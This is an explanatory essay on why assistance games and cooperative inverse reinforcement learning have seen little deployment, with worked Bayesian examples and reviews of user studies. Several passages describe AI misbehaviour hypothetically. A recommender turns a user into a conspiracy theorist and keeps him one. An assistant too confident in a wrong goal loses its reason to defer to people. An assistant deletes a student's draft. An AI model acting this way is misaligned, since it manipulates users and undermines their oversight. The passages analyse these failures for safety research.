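# Why assistance games have seen little practical deployment

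## What an assistance game is and what it takes to build one

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and an artificial assistant work towards the same goal, but only the person knows what the goal is. Both receive the same reward. The assistant starts with a list of possible goals and a probability for each, revises those probabilities as it watches the person, and picks the action that looks best given what it has learned. Its actions can include asking the person a question.

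Two research groups developed the model with different aims. At Oregon State University, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues proposed a version in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2007), intended for office software and for helping people with dementia. Their longer 2014 article of the same title worked out the theory and tested it on users. At the University of California, Berkeley, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues wrote *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) out of a concern for AI safety, because people are bad at writing down what they want a machine to do. They borrow a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward for picking up dirt, so its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt and pick it up again.

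One remedy is to infer the reward from behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. The Berkeley group saw two flaws in it. A robot that adopts the reward function it infers from watching people in the morning will learn to seek coffee for itself. A robot that only watches also learns poorly, because someone making coffee efficiently does not stop to show where the spare supplies are. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the robot's objective is always the person's reward, and the person is a player in the same game, free to explain and correct. Games of this kind are now commonly called assistance games. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) treats CIRL as the base case of this wider class, with one person and one robot.

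Few working products use assistance games in this formal sense. *Post-mortem-ing My Earliest ML Research Paper, 7 Years Later* (Lawrence Chan, 2026) discusses a variant of the game that Chan began developing in 2017. Chan writes that such formalisms "never really saw much traction", mainly because they were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings, and doubts that they were fruitful as theory either. By 2022 the field had settled on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that score highly according to a second model, itself trained to predict human ratings. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which describes an assistant built on an assistance game for the video game Minecraft, names two obstacles that deterred people: planning under uncertainty about the goal seemed computationally intractable,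 and the method needs an accurate model of how people respond to the assistant. Theoretical work continues, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a version in which the same two players interact repeatedly.

### The formal definition

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game as a tuple, a fixed list of ingredients. In lightly simplified notation it is

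M = ⟨S, Aᴴ, Aᴿ, T, Θ, r, P₀, γ⟩

where H stands for the human and R for the robot, or assistant. The table gives each ingredient and what it would be in a small kitchen where the assistant makes hot drinks.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states of the world | where the person stands, which drink is on the table |
| Aᴴ | the person's actions | step towards the kettle, answer a question |
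| Aᴿ | the assistant's actions | make tea, make coffee, ask, wait |
| T | the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | making tea puts tea on the table |
| Θ | the possible goals, each written θ | the person wants tea; the person wants coffee |
| r | the shared reward, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | plus 10 for the right drink, minus 5 for the wrong one, minus 1 for a question |
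| P₀ | the prior, a probability distribution over the first state and the goal | tea 0.6, coffee 0.4 |
| γ | a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards | 1, so that delay costs nothing |

The game begins with a random draw of the first state and θ from P₀. Only the person sees θ, but the assistant knows P₀ and everything else on the list. At each step, both players see the current state and choose their actions, each then sees what the other did, and T produces the next state. The reward counts for both players, but the assistant's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, may depend on past states and actions and not on the rewards, because they would often reveal the goal.

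The value of a pair of policies is the expected discounted sum of rewards, V(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]. A pair is optimal if no other pair has a higher value. One player's policy is a best response if it gives the highest value while the other player's policy stays fixed. The difference between an optimal pair and a best response matters because a builder can choose the assistant's policy but not the person's.

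Later versions change some details. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the players take turns, as they do in Fern and colleagues' model. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) gives each player a separate set of observations, since in most real settings neither side sees the whole world. The goal θ can be anything that determines the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that for a coding assistant it might be the set of tests the finished program should pass. In the standard game, θ stays constant and the person knows it perfectly. Chan found the assumption of perfect knowledge "very weird", since people often learn whether they like something, such as durian, by trying it. The variant Chan worked on dropped this assumption, which made inference harder because the assistant then needs a probability distribution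 over the person's own probability distribution over rewards.

### Tea or coffee, worked through

In the kitchen example from the table, suppose the person answers questions truthfully and the game ends once a drink is served. The assistant's *belief*, its current probability distribution over goals, is 0.6 for tea and 0.4 for coffee. Making tea immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4, and making coffee immediately has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−5) = 1. Asking subtracts 1 from the reward but ensures the right drink, so its expected value is 10 − 1 = 9. The assistant should ask because that has the highest expected value of the three.

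If tea is the right choice with probability p, making it without asking is worth 10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5. This exceeds 9, the value of asking, only when p is above 14/15, or about 0.93.

Now the person takes a step towards the kettle. Suppose someone who wants tea would do that with probability 0.9 and someone who wants coffee with probability 0.3. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the matching likelihood and rescales so that the results add up to one:

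0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so the new belief in tea is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12) ≈ 0.82.

Making tea is now worth about 7.3, up from 4 but still less than the 9 for asking, so the assistant should still ask. If a second step counts as new evidence of the same strength, it raises the belief to 0.931, just under the threshold. The assistant should make tea without asking only after a third step, which raises the belief to 0.976.

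The *value of information* is the expected gain in reward from learning something before acting. At the start, knowing the goal would raise the assistant's expected reward from 4 to 10, so a truthful answer is worth 6, and the assistant should ask if asking reduces its reward by less than that. After the person takes one step towards the kettle, the answer is worth only 2.7. *Information gain* is the expected fall in uncertainty, whether or not it changes what the assistant does. Watching a single step in this kitchen has an information gain of about 0.29 bits, but its value is zero as long as the assistant can ask for a penalty of 1, because it would then ask whichever way the person moved. A system that asks whatever is most informative can therefore pester people with questions whose answers don't change what it does.

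This assistant asks questions without having been programmed to be curious or polite. It asks because its reward depends on a goal it does not know, and asking reduces that reward less than a mistake would. The same uncertainty is the basis of the off-switch game, an argument that an assistant unsure of its goal has reason to let a person turn it off.

The likelihoods 0.9 and 0.3 have to come from somewhere. A common source is the assumption that people are *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that they choose actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

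P(a given s and θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(a, s, θ))

Here Q is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s with goal θ, and β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. Suppose β is 1 and the person can step towards either the kettle or the coffee machine. If the kettle step is better by 2.2 for a tea drinker, the odds in its favour are e^2.2, or about 9 to 1, which gives the 0.9 probability. If it is worse by 0.85 for a coffee drinker, the same formula gives 0.3. The person can therefore make mistakes, but is less likely to make those that lose more reward.

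β can be set too low or too high. At zero, the model treats the person's actions as pure noise, and the assistant learns nothing from them. At a very high setting, the model assumes flawless behaviour. Many different goals can then lead to exactly the same path, so a demonstrator can't show the assistant which goal is theirs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied β in simulation, and the robot did best at an intermediate level.

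### Why the person teaches

So far the person has just gone about getting a drink, but in an optimal pair of policies the person does more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show why with an example. A person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. At the start, the robot considers every value of θ equally likely.

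Suppose θ is 0.49, a slight preference for staples. Someone who ignores the robot will make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects this behaviour infers that θ is below 0.5, acts on the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples. These are worth 45.9 to the person, while 50 of each would be worth 50. If the person instead makes one paperclip and one staple, the robot makes 50 of each, so the person loses 0.02 now and gains 4.1 on the robot's turn.

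In the optimal solution, the person makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), while one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51. These totals are equal at θ = 41/92, which gives the lower limit. The reward function has no term for teaching, but the person still teaches because the robot's later actions count towards the person's own reward.

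The same group tried the idea on a larger problem, moving around a grid in which some areas are worth more than others. A program played the person and gave the robot one of two kinds of demonstration. The "expert" went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that spot was. The "instructive" demonstrator visited both high-value areas. Across 500 randomly drawn goals, the robot did significantly better after the instructive demonstrations, measured by how much less reward it earned than a robot given the goal. No people took part, so the experiment supports the mathematics of teaching but doesn't show whether users teach this way.

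That gap is serious, because a teaching action helps only if the assistant reads it as one. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* makes explicit that the belief update depends on the person's whole policy, including what the person would have done with other goals. A choice of one paperclip and one staple means that θ is exactly 0.5 if the person is ignoring the robot, but somewhere between 0.45 and 0.55 if the person is teaching it. The 2016 optimum assumes that the players could agree on a code beforehand, which the paper calls "clearly infeasible in reality". Hadfield-Menell's dissertation contains a starker case, in which a robot helps a person who is still learning which of several options gives the highest reward. If the person uses actions purely as a code, the pair can learn as fast as theoretically possible, but performance can be arbitrarily bad if the robot decodes the actions by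 a different rule from the person's.

### From a game to an assistance POMDP

Solving the whole game means computing both policies together. In the general case of two players with private information, the standard algorithms take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a shortcut that works because the person's only private information is θ. They imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the person a rule of the form "if you want tea, do this; if you want coffee, do that", and gives the assistant an action.

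The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of one agent acting over time when part of the state is hidden. Its hidden state consists only of the world state and θ, and an optimal assistant needs to remember only the current state and its belief. This greatly simplifies the problem, but with three human actions and 20 goals, the coordinator still has to choose among 3²⁰ rules, about 3.5 billion, at every step.

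Most builders take a more drastic shortcut and fix the person's policy in advance. They write down a *human model*, a rule that gives the probability of each human action for each goal, and treat the person as part of the environment. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing that finding the assistant's best response is then equivalent to solving a single-agent POMDP, which they call an *assistance POMDP*. In it, θ is hidden and the person's actions are observations. After each action, the assistant multiplies its belief in every θ by the probability that the human model gives that action under θ. The tea-and-coffee calculation was a small assistance POMDP whose human model assumed truthful answers.

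Fern and colleagues had worked this way from the start. Their "hidden-goal MDP" is the tuple ⟨S, G, A, A′, T, R, π, I_S, I_G⟩, in which G is a finite set of goals, A and A′ are the actions of the person and the assistant, and I_S and I_G are the distributions of the first state and the goal. The person's policy, π, is given as part of the problem, whereas in CIRL it is half of the solution. Fern and colleagues explicitly assume that the person is oblivious to the assistant's presence and beliefs, so the person in their model would not adjust a demonstration for the assistant's benefit. That may be a small loss for tasks like opening doors or finding folders.

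Their tests suggest that it can be. In one, 12 computer science graduate students moved through a grid of rooms to fetch an object while the assistant tried to open the right door ahead of them. The assistant cut the number of actions the users needed by more than half. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. The assistant could not ask questions in these experiments, and its method for choosing actions would have made poor use of them, because it scored each action as if all doubt about the goal would vanish after the next step. In the kitchen example, when waiting carries no penalty, this method scores waiting at 10 and asking at 9, so the assistant waits. Waiting works if the person is moving and soon reveals the goal, but it doesn't help someone who is sitting at the table expecting a drink.

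### What a builder must supply

For a real product, somebody has to do the work of supplying nearly every entry in the tuple, which comes to five things.

1. The possible goals, and a prior over them. Fern and colleagues' methods need the full set in advance, and they saw no clear way to learn it from observation, because goals, unlike states and actions, never appear directly. Most earlier studies, by Laidlaw and colleagues' count, used around ten goals or fewer. Their own Minecraft task has more than 10⁴⁰⁰.
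2. A human model. Fern and colleagues began with a Boltzmann-rational guess and corrected it from each user's recorded actions, which let the assistant be of some use from the first day.
3. The actions and observations on each side. Somebody must decide whether the assistant can ask, wait or undo, what each of these costs, and how much of the world either party can see.
4. A solver, meaning an algorithm that turns all this into a policy. Even with the person's policy fixed and a world free of chance events, Fern and colleagues proved the problem PSPACE-complete, a class for which nobody knows an efficient general method.
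5. A test with people. A simulated user who follows the assistant's own human model cannot reveal that the model is wrong. In some of Fern and colleagues' simulations the assistant planned with the very policy that drove the simulated user, and they note that its good results there are no surprise.

A mistake in one item spreads to the others. Suppose the coffee in the kitchen is instant, so a coffee drinker is as likely to head for the kettle as a tea drinker. Steps towards the kettle are then no evidence of either preference, and the probability that the person wants tea should stay at 0.6. An assistant that still uses 0.9 and 0.3 raises it to 0.976 after three steps and makes tea without asking. It calculates that this is worth 9.6, but the true value is 4, and it has passed up an option worth 9. The goals, prior, rewards and solver were all correct, and the person did nothing unusual.

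### Degrees of closeness, and what counts as deployment

People use "assistance game" for systems that have very different amounts of this machinery. These systems can be divided into four groups by how closely they follow the formal model.

| Degree | What the builders compute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Joint game solved | policies for the person and the assistant together | the paperclips and staples |
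| Assistance POMDP solved | the assistant's best response to a fixed human model | the tea-and-coffee assistant |
| Approximation with an explicit belief | probabilities over goals, with a simpler rule for choosing actions | Fern and colleagues' door-opener |
| Behaviour as if uncertain | no probabilities over goals; training or instructions lead the system to ask or hedge | a chatbot whose instructions tell it to check vague requests |

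Neural networks trained on assistance games are a little harder to classify because nobody can read a list of goals and probabilities out of them. Chan trained one against simulated people in the variant game, where it had to keep track of what it had seen in its internal memory. On some tasks, a conventional POMDP solver confirmed that the resulting policy was optimal. Such a network still solves, or attempts to solve, an assistance POMDP because its training maximised the shared reward against a fixed human model with a hidden goal. A chatbot that asks clarifying questions because human raters liked them was not trained this way, even if it behaves similarly in a short conversation.

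Deployment is separate from closeness. A system counts as deployed when people outside the research team use it for their own purposes, where they would ordinarily do the task, and for longer than a single session. A laboratory study in which the experimenter assigns the goals does not qualify, even if it succeeds. An assistance game counts as deployed only if the system in use also belongs to one of the first three rows of the table. Products in the last row are evidence of what builders chose instead.

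The door-opening study does not meet the first condition, because the program assigned each participant an object to fetch. Fern and colleagues came closer with an assistant that suggests folders when someone opens or saves a file. They tested it on 810 real requests in a hierarchy of 226 folders, but with a simulated user doing the clicking. The assistant reduced the average number of clicks to 1.23, from 1.37 with an existing folder predictor and 2.6 with the Windows default. The requests had been collected through the existing predictor's own interface. That predictor also took into account how many clicks its suggestions would require, but it made one prediction per request and did not revise it when the user ignored the suggestions and looked elsewhere.

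## Listing what the person might want

A builder must first write down the set of possible goals, Θ, and a prior over them. Theoretical work, up to the recent *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, takes both as given, but someone building an assistant for a real kitchen must decide which goals to include and how to represent them.

A *short list* contains each goal the person might have, such as tea or coffee, one of four doors, or one of the objects on a table. Updating the belief about which goal the person has takes little computation, and the builder can set the prior by counting past requests. But someone must name every goal in advance and edit the list whenever a new jar appears on the shelf.

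A *weighted sum of features* can represent many more goals with a few numbers. A feature is a measurable property of what happens, such as how hot the drink is or how far a robot's hand stays from a laptop. An outcome's score is θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + θ₃φ₃ and so on, where each φ is a feature and each θ is a weight for how much the person cares about it. The goal is the set of weights. Someone still has to design the features, and the method takes more computation. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) reports that dividing even a small space of weights into a grid made updating too slow for a robot that must react while someone pushes its arm. People also may not demonstrate a feature the way its designer expects. One feature in the study added up the distance between the robot's hand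 and the table at every point on the hand's path, so the ideal demonstration dropped the hand to table height at once and kept it there. Most people lowered it gradually, which the robot interpreted as error.

In a *structured space*, rules define how parts combine into goals, as a grammar defines how words combine into sentences. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft task has such a space, in which each goal is a house to build. There are far too many possible houses to store a probability for each, so the developer needs an approximation. The developer also has to design the prior carefully, because almost every random arrangement of blocks is something nobody wants.

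Goals can also be sentences in natural language. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), a language model adds and reweighs these goals as a conversation goes on. The list can then include almost anything a person can say, but the result is harder to check because open-ended goals need scoring criteria tailored to each case.

### When the right goal is missing

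Bayes' rule shifts probability among the goals on the list but cannot add a new one, because a missing goal has, in effect, a prior of zero, and zero times any likelihood is zero. The probabilities of the listed goals must add up to one, so the assistant can become certain of a goal the person does not have.

Suppose the person in the kitchen wants cocoa, but the builder listed only tea and coffee. The cocoa tin is by the kettle and the milk is by the coffee machine, so the person goes back and forth, taking ten steps towards each. As before, a tea drinker steps towards the kettle with probability 0.9 and a coffee drinker with probability 0.3. Each step towards the kettle multiplies the odds of tea over coffee by 0.9/0.3 = 3, and each step towards the coffee machine multiplies them by 0.1/0.7 = 1/7. The odds started at 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so after twenty steps they are

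1.5 × 3¹⁰ × (1/7)¹⁰ ≈ 0.0003.

The assistant is now 99.97% sure that the person wants coffee, even though neither kind of drinker would be likely to pace about like this. Its belief reflects only which of the two goals fits the pacing less badly, and more pacing makes it surer still. Asking the person might not correct this, because the answer "neither" has probability zero under both goals, and Bayes' rule would then divide zero by zero. An assistant this sure of a wrong goal may also lose its reason to defer to the person.

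Bobu and colleagues let the robot account for the possibility that every goal on its list is wrong. The robot infers the goal along with β, the setting for how reliably the person picks better actions. If some goal explains the person's movements well, that goal and a high β both become more probable. If no goal does, a low β becomes more probable, meaning the movements look random, and the robot's belief stays spread almost evenly over the goals.

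They tested this with 12 people who guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard to a table, past a laptop. The robot had a feature for distance from the laptop but none for distance from the person's body. When the researchers asked people to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right goal. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies, its confidence stayed low, as it should. But when the person started from a different position, some of the paths that avoided the body also avoided the laptop. The robot inferred from one of these paths, with high confidence, that the person cared about the laptop.

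In another 12-person study, participants pushed the arm to correct it during a task. When the correction concerned something outside the robot's features, inferring β brought the robot significantly closer to the intended behaviour than keeping β fixed. Participants noticed less unwanted learning, but they did not rate the robot significantly better at doing the task the way they wanted. Inferring β can stop a robot from learning something false, but it doesn't identify which feature is missing.

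A richer goal space is less likely to leave out what the person wants, but Bobu and colleagues point out that it is also more likely to contain a wrong goal that fits what the person did. The robot then needs many more examples, and more varied ones, before it can detect that no goal in the space fits them all.

### A supplied list compared with a camera

Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, measured what a wrong list does to users. They worked on *shared autonomy*, in which a person's input and a program's assistance together control one robot. Eighteen people recruited on a university campus used a joystick to move a robot arm, under three conditions:

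- Direct control, with no assistance.
- Assistance with a supplied list of object locations.
- Assistance that finds the objects with a camera on the robot's wrist, which the researchers call Vision-Only Shared Autonomy (VOSA).

VOSA first removes the table and background from the camera's 3D image. An off-the-shelf detector counts the objects, a clustering algorithm divides the remaining points into that many groups, and the centre of each group becomes a possible goal. The program then scores each goal by how well the joystick command points towards the object (weighted 0.3) and how close the robot's hand is to it (weighted 0.7). The higher the best score, the more the program steers, up to 80%.

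These scores are not probabilities, and the program does not plan ahead, so VOSA is not an assistance game. It is still a good test of the goal list, because the supplied-list condition used the same scoring and blending. Both forms of assistance also received a correct list of places to put objects down, so they differed only in how they found the objects to pick up.

| Task | Supplied list | Time | Effort (joystick input) | Preference |
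|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move two objects to pedestals | correct | VOSA faster than direct control, and within 10.5% (8.27 seconds) of the supplied list | both forms of assistance needed less than direct control; VOSA within 16.3% of the supplied list | supplied list slightly ahead, the other two tied |
| Shelve drinks while a helper unpacks more | out of date once objects moved | both forms of assistance faster than direct control; VOSA 1.7% faster than the supplied list, not significant | both needed less than direct control; VOSA 7.7% less than the supplied list, not significant | majority for VOSA |
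| Grasp an object behind two others | target missing | VOSA significantly faster than the supplied list | VOSA needed significantly less than the supplied list | majority for VOSA, 38% for direct control, nobody for the supplied list |

An out-of-date list did little measurable harm, but leaving the target off the list did much more. The two listed objects stood in front of the target, on either side of the path to it. As the hand came near them, the closeness term alone kept their scores high, even while the user steered elsewhere. One participant complained that the robot was "stuck in an infinite loop" as it switched between the two wrong objects. Users could reach the target only because the program never took more than 80% of the control.

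Participants rated each condition from 1 to 7. In the missing-target task, average frustration was 5.28 with the supplied list, 2.11 with VOSA and 1.61 with direct control, while average trust was 2.06, 5.06 and 4.33 respectively. Direct control also performed significantly better than the supplied list. An empty list would have served these users better than an incomplete one, because with an empty list the assistance reduces to direct control.

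Belsare and colleagues designed this task to be easy with a joystick and hard with the incomplete list, so it is evidence of how much harm a missing goal can do, not of how often goals are missing. VOSA also limits the kinds of goals in advance. It can detect a new bottle, but every goal it finds is an object to grasp, so it cannot represent the goal of pushing a bottle aside. Three of the 18 participants preferred direct control in every task, even when the list was right.

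### People still learning what they like

A camera can add a bottle to the list, but the program still assumes that the user wants a particular bottle and knows which one. The variant of the game that Chan began developing in 2017 drops the assumption that the user knows. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) builds on a standard model in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and learns about them only by trying them. In the paper's version, the person suggests an option to the robot, the robot decides which option to carry out, and only the person observes the reward.

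If the person already knows the best option and makes only random mistakes, the robot can help by simply carrying out whatever the person has suggested most often. Its expected total loss then stays finite however long the game runs. Chan and colleagues proved that the same robot can keep losing reward forever if the person is still learning.

Suppose the person knows how good tea is and has just discovered a new coffee that is better on average. The person always asks for whichever has been better so far. If the first cup of coffee happens to be bad, the person asks for tea, the robot settles on tea as the most frequent request, and neither of them tries coffee again. The person could have got stuck on tea without the robot, but the robot makes the mistake permanent because it treats a repeated request as a settled taste and has no reason to offer another cup of coffee.

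A robot that treats a person's occasional experiments as mistakes will override them, which can leave the person worse off than having no robot. Chan and colleagues simulated games of 50 rounds with four options, each giving a reward of one or zero. One simulated learner usually chose the option with the best record and tried a random one a tenth of the time. Compared with no assistance, a robot that assumed fixed preferences lowered this learner's reward by 3.95 points, while a robot trained on the right model of the learner raised it by 2.13. For four of the five learning rules they tested, a robot that ignored learning was worse than no robot.

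When it could either act or let the person act, the robot that modelled the person's learning first tried options for the person, then watched what the person chose, and finally acted on what it had seen. This robot needs a model of how the person learns, and a builder can get that model wrong too. A robot trained to help a nearly ideal learner reduced the reward of all but one of the simulated people. A robot trained on the occasional experimenter did better, and helped all four imperfect learners. The study included no real people, and Chan and colleagues give the simulated people's simple learning rules as a main limitation.

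### Preferences that the assistant can change

Tastes also change after people have formed them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' recent learning algorithms let θ differ from one round to the next, and both players' reward depends on its current value. This works for someone who wants tea in the morning and coffee after lunch, but it doesn't settle what an assistant should do when its own actions change the person's tastes.

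*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies a model in which each action can alter θ as well as the world. In its main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He rates this action −100 at first, but seeing the material turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, converting him adds −100 once and +100 at every later step, so the total is positive from the third step on.

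Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences prevents this, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the highest-scoring policy is to keep him one and to draw him back if he drifts away. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's great ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one even though he is unhappy.

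A standard assistance game has one fixed θ, so a builder who applies it to Bob must decide which version of his changing preferences θ represents. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to make this choice and found a flaw in each.

| Which preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The system gains by making the person easier to please |
| Those the person ends up with | Earlier objections to the influence do not count at all |
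| Those the person starts with | The system locks them in, or serves them after the person has come to hate the result |
| Those the person would have developed without the system | The system can't help the person improve on that course, and may still push them off it |
| Those of each moment, on condition that the system never alters their course | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
| Those of the present moment, with no planning ahead | Clickbait still pays at once, and the system is less capable |
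| One set that the designer considers correct | The designer must make the moral choice, and the system may still push the person away from that set |
| All that the person could come to have, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

The examples are deliberately tiny, and they prove only that each rule can fail, not that it usually does. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without solving the problem. The problem hardly arises for a drinks assistant, but it is more serious for a therapy or teaching assistant, whose users want the assistant to change them.

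### Several people with different goals

Many assistants would serve a household or an office. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to one robot and several people, each with a private reward function. The robot maximises some combination of their rewards, such as the sum or the reward of the worst-off person. But each person wants the robot to serve their own reward, so the game is no longer fully cooperative, and people may have reason to mislead the robot.

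Suppose an assistant sets an office thermostat to the average of what two people choose. Ann wants 20 degrees and Ben wants 24, so honest choices give 22. If Ben chooses 28 instead, the average is 24, which is what he wants. In a second paper that year, subtitled *Definition and Collegial Mechanisms*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed that the same kind of exaggeration works against a common way of learning from demonstrations. That method matches the average of the features in everyone's demonstrations, and a person who knows the other demonstrations can quickly compute the best exaggeration.

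No rule removes the problem completely. A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard implies that a rule that always makes honesty a person's best strategy must either limit the choice to two outcomes, let one person decide, or pick at random between rules of these kinds. The same paper cites Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations, as a real case of exaggeration. Within 24 hours, pranksters had trained it to make racist remarks by sending it extreme ones.

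The proposed fix is to learn from choices that directly affect the people making them. If Ben must sit in a room at 28 degrees while he demonstrates, exaggeration is less attractive. Fickinger and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy once people care enough about the direct results of their own demonstrations. Caring less than that still helps. In a vote with three people and three options, a voter can gain from dishonesty for a third of the possible preferences. If each person's own choice also matters to them as much as the group's result, the share falls to a ninth. This favours assistants that learn from ordinary use over those that learn from ratings or special training sessions, where exaggerating has no direct downside for the user.

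### Values that no single scale ranks

Even one person with settled tastes may not have the kind of goal that the game requires. A reward function gives every outcome a number, so it must rank any two outcomes or treat them as equal. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in arguing that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If so, the θ that the assistant is trying to learn does not exist. A longer list of possible goals does not help, because each goal on it is a complete ranking, so the assistant must still assume that the person has one.

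Incomparable options are different from equally good ones. Suppose someone cannot choose between a job near family and a job abroad. If the two were exactly equal, an extra £100 a year for the job abroad would be enough to make them choose it, but most people would still be undecided.

One reply is to keep the assistance game but drop the demand for a complete ranking. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) points out that people who rate a language model's answers usually have to pick one of two, even when they can't compare them. They may pick the other if they see the same pair again. The paper proves that such a person looks less than fully rational to a robot that assumes a complete ranking. The robot then has less reason to defer to the person, because it takes their choices for errors. The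 paper proposes letting the person's preferences be incomplete, so that "I can't compare these" counts as information about what the person values.

Another reply is to score each value separately and discard only options that score worse than some alternative on every value. Spizzirri accepts that this describes human values better, but objects that several options will usually remain and the assistant has to act on one. It must then weigh the values after all, choose arbitrarily, or hand the decision back to the person. Handing it back is reasonable for someone choosing between jobs, who would want to decide anyway, but impractical for another of Spizzirri's examples, a content moderation system that must balance free expression against users' safety in case after case.

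Spizzirri also allows that a fixed specification is often adequate for a bounded tool that people monitor from outside. Opening doors and shelving drinks are such tasks, so incommensurable values can't explain why so few narrow assistance games reached users. A more likely explanation is that the robot's list of possible goals left out what the person wanted, as it did when people fought the robot for an unlisted object.

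## Modelling how the person acts

Even with a complete list of possible goals, an assistant can't infer which one a person has until someone specifies how a person with each goal would behave. In the kitchen, a step towards the kettle was evidence for tea only because the human model assigned that step a higher probability for tea drinkers than for coffee drinkers. If the two probabilities were swapped, the same step would be evidence for coffee. The assistant can't learn these probabilities just by watching the person, because it sees the steps but not the goal.

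### Why behaviour alone does not reveal a goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that without further assumptions, the goal and the human model cannot be learned together by finding the combination that best fits a long record of behaviour. They divide a person into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes every bias and bad habit. A pair fits the evidence if p(R) = π, where π is the person's policy. The proof assumes the observer already knows π perfectly, so more observation would not help.

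Suppose someone makes tea every morning. All of these explanations fit:

- The person wants tea and acts sensibly.
- The person hates tea and always does the worst thing for their own goals.
- The person wants nothing, and makes tea out of habit.
- The person wants only to make these exact movements, one at a time.

Any other reward function fits too, because one can pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and produces π. So whatever policy an assistant follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

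Scientists usually deal with such surplus explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, written K. Take the simplest pair that fits. Applying its planner to its reward gives π, which takes only a few more instructions. A few more again turn π into the habit explanation: "ignore the reward and do this". Therefore

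K(habit explanation) ≤ K(simplest pair that fits) + a small constant.

The explanation in terms of exact movements is just as simple. The explanation that reverses the person's goal needs only two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner, so a preference for simplicity doesn't distinguish a person's goal from its exact opposite.

These results hold for any programming language in which such operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than the silly ones. It would have to specify, for example, how far an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. Even if Armstrong and Mindermann are wrong about this, the minus signs alone defeat the method.

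People still guess one another's goals, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others want and what counts as reasonable. A builder has to put some of these assumptions into the system by hand, usually in its model of the human.

### What builders assume instead

The strictest human model is perfect rationality, in which the person always takes a best action. Under this model a mistake has probability zero, so a single mistake permanently rules out the person's true goal. The Boltzmann-rational model gives mistakes some probability but treats them as random, while people also repeat the same mistakes.

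Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A model that allows only random error can't distinguish this student, who underestimated the work, from one who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A model that assumes the wrong bias can do worse. If it assumes that the student overvalues short-term rewards, it may infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and an assistant trying to help might delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

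In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Shah mostly accepted the Boltzmann model as a reasonable default, because it gives every action some probability and makes better actions more likely. But Shah expected the model to treat a mistake that someone always makes as something they want.

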